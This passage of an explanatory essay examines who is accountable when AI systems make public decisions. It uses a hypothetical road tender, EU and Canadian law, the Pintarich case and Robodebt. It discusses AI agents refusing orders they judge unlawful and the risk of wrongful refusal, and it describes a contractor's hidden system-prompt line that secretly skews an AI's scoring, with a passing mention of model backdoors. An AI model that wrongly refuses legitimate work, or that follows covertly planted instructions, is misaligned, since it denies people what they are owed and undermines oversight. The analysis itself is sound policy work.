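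Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise the woman correctly, and the company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. But within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company. The driver, who had been looking down before the crash, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

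Green describes a case from Detroit that is closer to a government decision. Police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work and said the technology had not failed, although he had also admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated properly, but the chief, not the detective, had chosen to use the system.

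In the road tender, the official who signed at 14:09 is in the same position. A contractor's employee added the line about depots, a manager set the quota of 60 files, and somebody decided the screen would show a ranking but not the system prompt. Only the official's name is on the award. If a court annuls it, the town can discipline the official without changing anything else.

Elish notes that blame does not always fall this way. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. Investigators traced the fault to the software, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and after months of inquiry, investigators had already implicated the manufacturer by the time the story became public. This suggests that a good decision record could protect an official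 as well as expose one. If the record includes the full prompt, the official can show where the extra five points came from.

Her concept describes how the public and the press assign blame, and leaves legal liability aside. It should not be used to excuse every reviewer, because an official who could have read the proposals and chose not to is partly responsible for the result. The five conditions help distinguish that official from one who could not have read them. The more of these conditions the town failed to provide, the more blame belongs to whoever organised the work.

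The Albanian Constitutional Court's principles stop a minister from blaming Diella, but not from blaming the expert who signed its recommendation. The government has not said how much time experts will have, what they will see on screen, or what will happen to an expert who often refuses to sign.

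## Which accountability mechanisms would an AI official need?

Disciplining the official who signed at 14:09 would do little for Firm A, which wants the road contract or compensation for losing it. To get either, the firm has to learn that software scored its proposal, find out why it lost, and reach someone who can reverse the award. Several countries have rules that would help, though many protect only individuals or bind only companies.

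### Legal authority and notice

Firm A's lawyer would start by asking what law allows the town to use the system. Albania's Constitutional Court wants a clear legal framework for public AI that can affect people's rights. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more specific. It prohibits decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, the person has explicitly consented to it, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that those safeguards must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their own view and challenge the decision.

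Article 22 protects only people, so Firm A, a company, can't rely on it. A self-employed builder who bid under her own name might be able to.

Canada has detailed rules on telling people that software is involved in a decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments. Before using a system, a department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about how it will reduce that risk, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The answers place the system on a level from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high and irreversible impact). Under the directive's 2023 text, a department using a system at level II or above must announce in plain language that software will make all or part of the decision. At levels III and IV, it must also publish documentation about the system.

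According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems even if they only give an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation, and it protects businesses as well as individuals. If a federal department ran the road tender, the directive would probably cover the marks for the proposals but not the price points, because the guide excludes calculations from published formulas.

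However, the directive has large gaps. It does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces, and it exempts national security systems and most systems from before April 2020. The department also answers the questionnaire itself, so an optimistic answer about risk can put a system on level I, which requires no notice.

### Reasons

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as SCHUFA, after a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score it had given her and roughly how it calculated scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The lender couldn't have explained the score either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

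The court closed this gap by holding that calculating the score is itself a decision if the score plays a "determining role" in what the lender does. A government agency that signs nearly every recommendation its system makes should therefore expect a court to treat those recommendations as decisions, despite the signatures.

Whether the ruling applies is less certain where officials sometimes disagree with the system. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the ruling rests on a factual finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The court gave no percentage. An agency whose officials overrule one recommendation in ten could argue that its system does not determine the outcome, and a rejected applicant would need the agency's own records to dispute that.

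A second case settled much of what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company that ran the check must describe the procedure it actually applied, so the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

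A language model's written reasons may omit what determined a mark, so a town that relied on them could not be sure it was describing the procedure it actually applied. The court's suggestion of changing the data suits language models better, because the town can leave the depot out of Firm B's proposal and mark it again to see whether the mark changes. But the Austrian customer already had a final judgment against Dun & Bradstreet when the dispute reached the court in Luxembourg, and few people would go to court repeatedly over €10 a month.

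Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, companies that lose a public tender can ask why their bid was rejected and what relative advantages the winning bid had. A town that used an AI to score bids would have to explain why the winner scored higher, but the directive does not expressly entitle the losing company to see the AI's system prompt.

### An appeal needs a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled against a taxpayer because no official had made the decision announced in a computer-generated letter. Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to waive the interest. An officer typed some details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the resulting letter before it went out. The letter said the office would accept A$839,115.43, including interest,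 which was about A$318,000 less than Pintarich owed.

Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money and paid on time. In 2016 the tax office decided to waive only part of the interest. He argued that the office had already waived nearly all of the interest in 2014 and could not decide again.

All three judges agreed that the letter seemed to settle the whole debt, but two held that it was not a decision, because nobody in the office had reached a conclusion about the interest. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explained that their test requires a mental process as well as an outward act. Australia's High Court refused to hear an appeal, according to Campbell's *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (2018).

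Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that an agency should not be able to disown a letter that everyone would take for a decision, and that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when machines increasingly make decisions. The majority thought such mix-ups would be rare. Kerr has the better argument when letters are automated, since a citizen cannot know what an official was thinking.

The test could also harm people who want to challenge an automated decision. If a system awarded the road contract on its own, the town could argue that nobody had reached a conclusion, so a court had nothing to review. Parliament can prevent this by law. Kerr cited an Australian statute on business names under which a computer's decision counts as the agency's own. But such a law also makes it easier for an agency to issue thousands of decisions that no official has considered.

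Somebody must be able to reverse an AI official's decisions. At levels III and IV, Canada's directive requires a human to make the final decision. It also requires departments to tell people about any appeal already open to them, but it doesn't create new ones.

Under EU procurement law, a public body must normally wait at least ten days after announcing the winner of a larger contract before signing it. A losing bidder can use that time to ask an independent review body to stop the award. Ten days is not long to obtain the decision record and have an engineer rerun three proposals. Bidders may also be too afraid to appeal, as the alleged threats over AKSHI's tenders suggest.

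### Compensation and suspension

If the town has already signed with Firm B, Firm A may be able to get only damages. EU procurement law requires member states to make damages available to bidders harmed by a breach, but A will usually have to show that it would have won, or at least had a real chance of winning. A complete decision record would make this unusually easy to show, because A wins by 76 points to 74 under the approved prompt. Without the record, A could show only that something irregular had happened.

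The town should also stop using the system until somebody finds the fault. The EU's AI Act requires a public body to suspend a system if the body has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty covers only systems the Act counts as high-risk, and the body judges its own system.

A judge will be slow to suspend a procurement system if nobody at the town hall can still evaluate bids by hand. Canada's directive addresses this problem by requiring departments, at the higher impact levels, to have a plan for continuing their work if the system is unavailable.

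### Somebody to question

Each Canadian system has a responsible official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that uses it. If the official ignores the directive, the Treasury Board can take any measure the Financial Administration Act allows. But a person denied a benefit by the system cannot demand a penalty, and the Board may prefer not to embarrass a colleague.

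The Albanian decree names the prime minister, Edi Rama, as responsible for Diella. The constitution requires members of the government to answer deputies' questions within three weeks. Since the Constitutional Court found that Diella is not a minister, questions about the system go to Rama, which is better than having an avatar reply. But a prime minister with a majority can answer vaguely without much risk, and deputies who have not seen the prompts or logs can hardly contradict him. A parliament would learn more from such questions if a committee could demand the decision record and question the people who maintain the system.

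### Whom do the audit rules reach?

Canada's directive gives auditors unusually good access to bought software. When a department uses a supplier's product, it must keep every released version. The government must also keep the right to test those versions, and to authorise outsiders to test them, for an audit, investigation or court case. The review before launch is less demanding. At level II, the department can meet the requirement by consulting one expert, who may be a vendor it has hired.

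American rules mostly apply to companies. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. As passed, it did not require an outside audit. California's privacy regulator has ordered some large businesses to have independent cybersecurity audits every year, with the first reports due in 2028.

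Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has forbidden employers, including state agencies and towns, to use AI in a way that discriminates. It also requires them to tell workers when they use AI for decisions such as hiring or promotion. Enforcement depends on complaints rather than audits.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

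| Rule | Who must comply | Outside audit | Reaches the public body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | The government can authorise one | Yes |
| California's Senate Bill 53, as passed | The largest AI developers | Not required | No |
| California's privacy regulations | Some large businesses | Yes, of cybersecurity | No |
| Illinois's civil rights law | Employers, including public ones | Not required | Yes, for employment decisions |
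| White House accord | Six companies that volunteered | Yes, but unenforceable | No |

An auditor at OpenAI might find a backdoor in a base model, which no town could do alone. But that auditor would never see the line about depots, because the town's contractor added it after OpenAI delivered the model. State auditors such as the Netherlands Court of Audit can inspect the contractor's changes.

### Would the AI Act treat a tender-scoring system as high-risk?

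The AI Act requires several of these mechanisms for high-risk systems, including logs, human oversight and a right to an explanation. DW reported that the Act classifies systems like Diella as high-risk, and Nikolic, in *Democracy Meets AI*, wrote that Diella would be high-risk if it operated in the EU. Neither claim fits the text of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Annex III does not include public procurement among its eight areas, which are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The closest entry covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether "natural persons" qualify for essential benefits and services. It does not cover awarding a road contract to Firm A, because the contract is not a benefit and the firm is not a natural person. Another entry covers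 the creditworthiness of natural persons, so it might apply to a procurement system that checked a self-employed builder's credit, but not to one that marks companies' proposals.

The European Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the eight areas. Adding procurement would therefore probably take a new law. The Act contains no general rule that a human must review and sign off every algorithm that influences public administration in the EU, although DW reported that there is one.

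There is a reasonable case for changing the list. The Act focuses on harm to individuals, and a company that loses a contract can usually afford a lawyer. But a rigged tender also harms the people who pay for the road and drive on it, and they cannot appeal.

In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. This is the current timetable, using the dates the National Law Review reported for the postponed duties.

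| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as some kinds of social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Older general-purpose models must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
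| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Governments may have longer to bring systems they already use into compliance. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a deadline of August 2030 for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

### Robodebt as a test

Australia had most of the mechanisms on Firm A's list when its government began the Robodebt scheme in 2015. The scheme was meant to recover benefits overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). It relied on income averaging, which is simple enough to check by hand.

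Suppose a student has no income from July to December and claims benefits, then earns A$26,000 from January to June. Averaging spreads that income over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. The student truthfully reported no income while claiming, but averaging makes it look as if they hid A$1,000 of earnings in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The department would then demand money back unless the student could prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips several years old.

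In November 2014, the government's lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the Law Society Journal. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, nevertheless began a pilot in April 2015.

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Legal advice, 2014 | The scheme went ahead despite it |
| Cabinet approval, 2015 | An official intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the submission |
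| Public criticism, from 2016 | The government continued for three more years |
| Ombudsman's investigation, 2017 | An official intentionally misled the investigators |
| Appeals to a tribunal, 2017 | A tribunal member rejected debts based on averaging, but the department kept using it in other cases |
| Outside legal advice, 2018 | One department did not urgently pass it on to the other |
| A lawsuit and the Solicitor-General's advice, 2019 | The government stopped relying on averaging alone |

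The tribunal appeals freed successful applicants from their debts but did not stop the department from sending other people demands based on the same arithmetic. The department accepted its losses in individual cases and did not appeal to a higher court, whose ruling could have ended the practice.

A case about the method itself finally stopped averaging. Deanna Amato, a benefit recipient, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that the government had no proper legal basis for debts that relied solely on averaging, according to Lawyers Weekly. The government abandoned such debts in November, and later that month conceded in court that Amato's was invalid.

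The people accused under the scheme suffered most of the harm. Some went without food and some took their own lives, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017 (Michael West Media, *‘Grossly disappointing’*, 2026).

Compensation for robodebt's victims came slowly. A 2021 settlement led to payments of about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Lawyers for the victims later appealed, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. About 125,000 registered claimants will share this, an average of A$3,800 each. The scheme was intended to save taxpayers money, but it has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

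By June 2024 the Public Service Commission had found that four serving and three former public servants had breached their duties over robodebt, with penalties ranging from reprimands and fines to demotion, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. That month the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) declined to investigate six people whom a royal commission had referred to it. The NACC's inspector later found that the NACC's head had committed misconduct in making that decision, according to Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece.

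After a new investigation, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) reported that Mark Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading the officials who prepared the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson had done so by misleading the ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services when the scheme began and later became prime minister. It did not refer anyone for criminal charges.

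Robodebt's central mistake was a simple division, with no language model, secret weights or hidden instruction involved, yet it took five years from the first legal warning to end the averaging. Better explanations or logs alone would probably not have stopped it sooner, because officials already knew about the legal problem and kept it from the people who could have acted. The scheme lacked an independent body with the right to see the legal advice and the power to suspend the system for everyone.

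The royal commission proposed a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions, but the government had not set one up by June 2024, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*. In March 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

### Whom should an AI official obey?

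Every safeguard in the Robodebt case depended on a person who could have objected. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to object too, by refusing any order that would break the law, whoever gives it. They are especially concerned about governments, where an agent that obeyed every order could become what they call an "AI henchman".

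Like Davidson and colleagues, who warn about coups, they start from the worry that obedient software will replace officials who might have refused orders. They add that the threat of prison can deter a human official from obeying an unlawful order, but not an AI agent. A minister who only wanted to favour one road builder would also benefit from this obedience.

The main objection to letting a model refuse orders it considers unlawful is that the developer trains the model, so the developer's view of the law would shape what an elected government can do. Defence Secretary Hegseth complained that Anthropic wanted a veto over his department. His complaint was about contract terms, but it would apply more strongly to a model that refused orders on its own. Lawyers often disagree about what a law permits, and a model can be wrong. A benefits system that mistakenly refused to make payments could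 do as much harm as one that obeyed an unlawful order.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because Hegseth asked for "any lawful use" and an agent that refused only unlawful orders would in principle respect that. They disagree about whether the agent, the government's lawyers or a court should judge a doubtful order. In a democracy, the developer should not settle that question alone. Parliament could publicly define which orders a system must refuse, limit these to clear violations, and require the system to send doubtful orders to an official outside the ministry. A system that refused an order would stop and report rather than secretly work against the government.

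In the road tender, this could be modest. Software could compare the system prompt with the published tender rules, find that the rules never mention a depot, and hold up the evaluation until the town's auditor had looked at it. This would take no deep legal judgement, and the developer would have no say in the result.

Robodebt shows how a duty to refuse unlawful orders could fail. An AI agent ordered to average incomes in 2015 might have refused if it had seen the legal advice of November 2014. But an official who misled colleagues about a Cabinet submission could also have told the agent that the lawyers had approved the scheme. An agent can judge an order only on the facts it receives, so a duty to refuse would work best if somebody outside the department could give it those facts.

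### Should the AI be a legal person?

A legal person can own property, owe duties and be sued. Companies are legal persons although they have no minds, so in principle a law could give an AI system the same status. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested studying whether to make the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. Supporters argue that a victim would have a clear defendant, even if nobody could prove which developer, contractor or official had caused the harm.

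The case against making an official personally liable is stronger when the official is an AI. The system has no money unless somebody gives it some, and a fine cannot deter it. The people who configured it could also use it to avoid liability, as owners sometimes use a company with no assets. Firm A would win its case against the software but have nothing to collect, and the contractor and the town would owe nothing.

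O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law place duties on AI agents without giving them rights or full personhood. That would give developers a legal standard to train towards, but it would not compensate Firm A. A law could ensure compensation more simply by making the town liable for whatever its system does and requiring the town to carry insurance.
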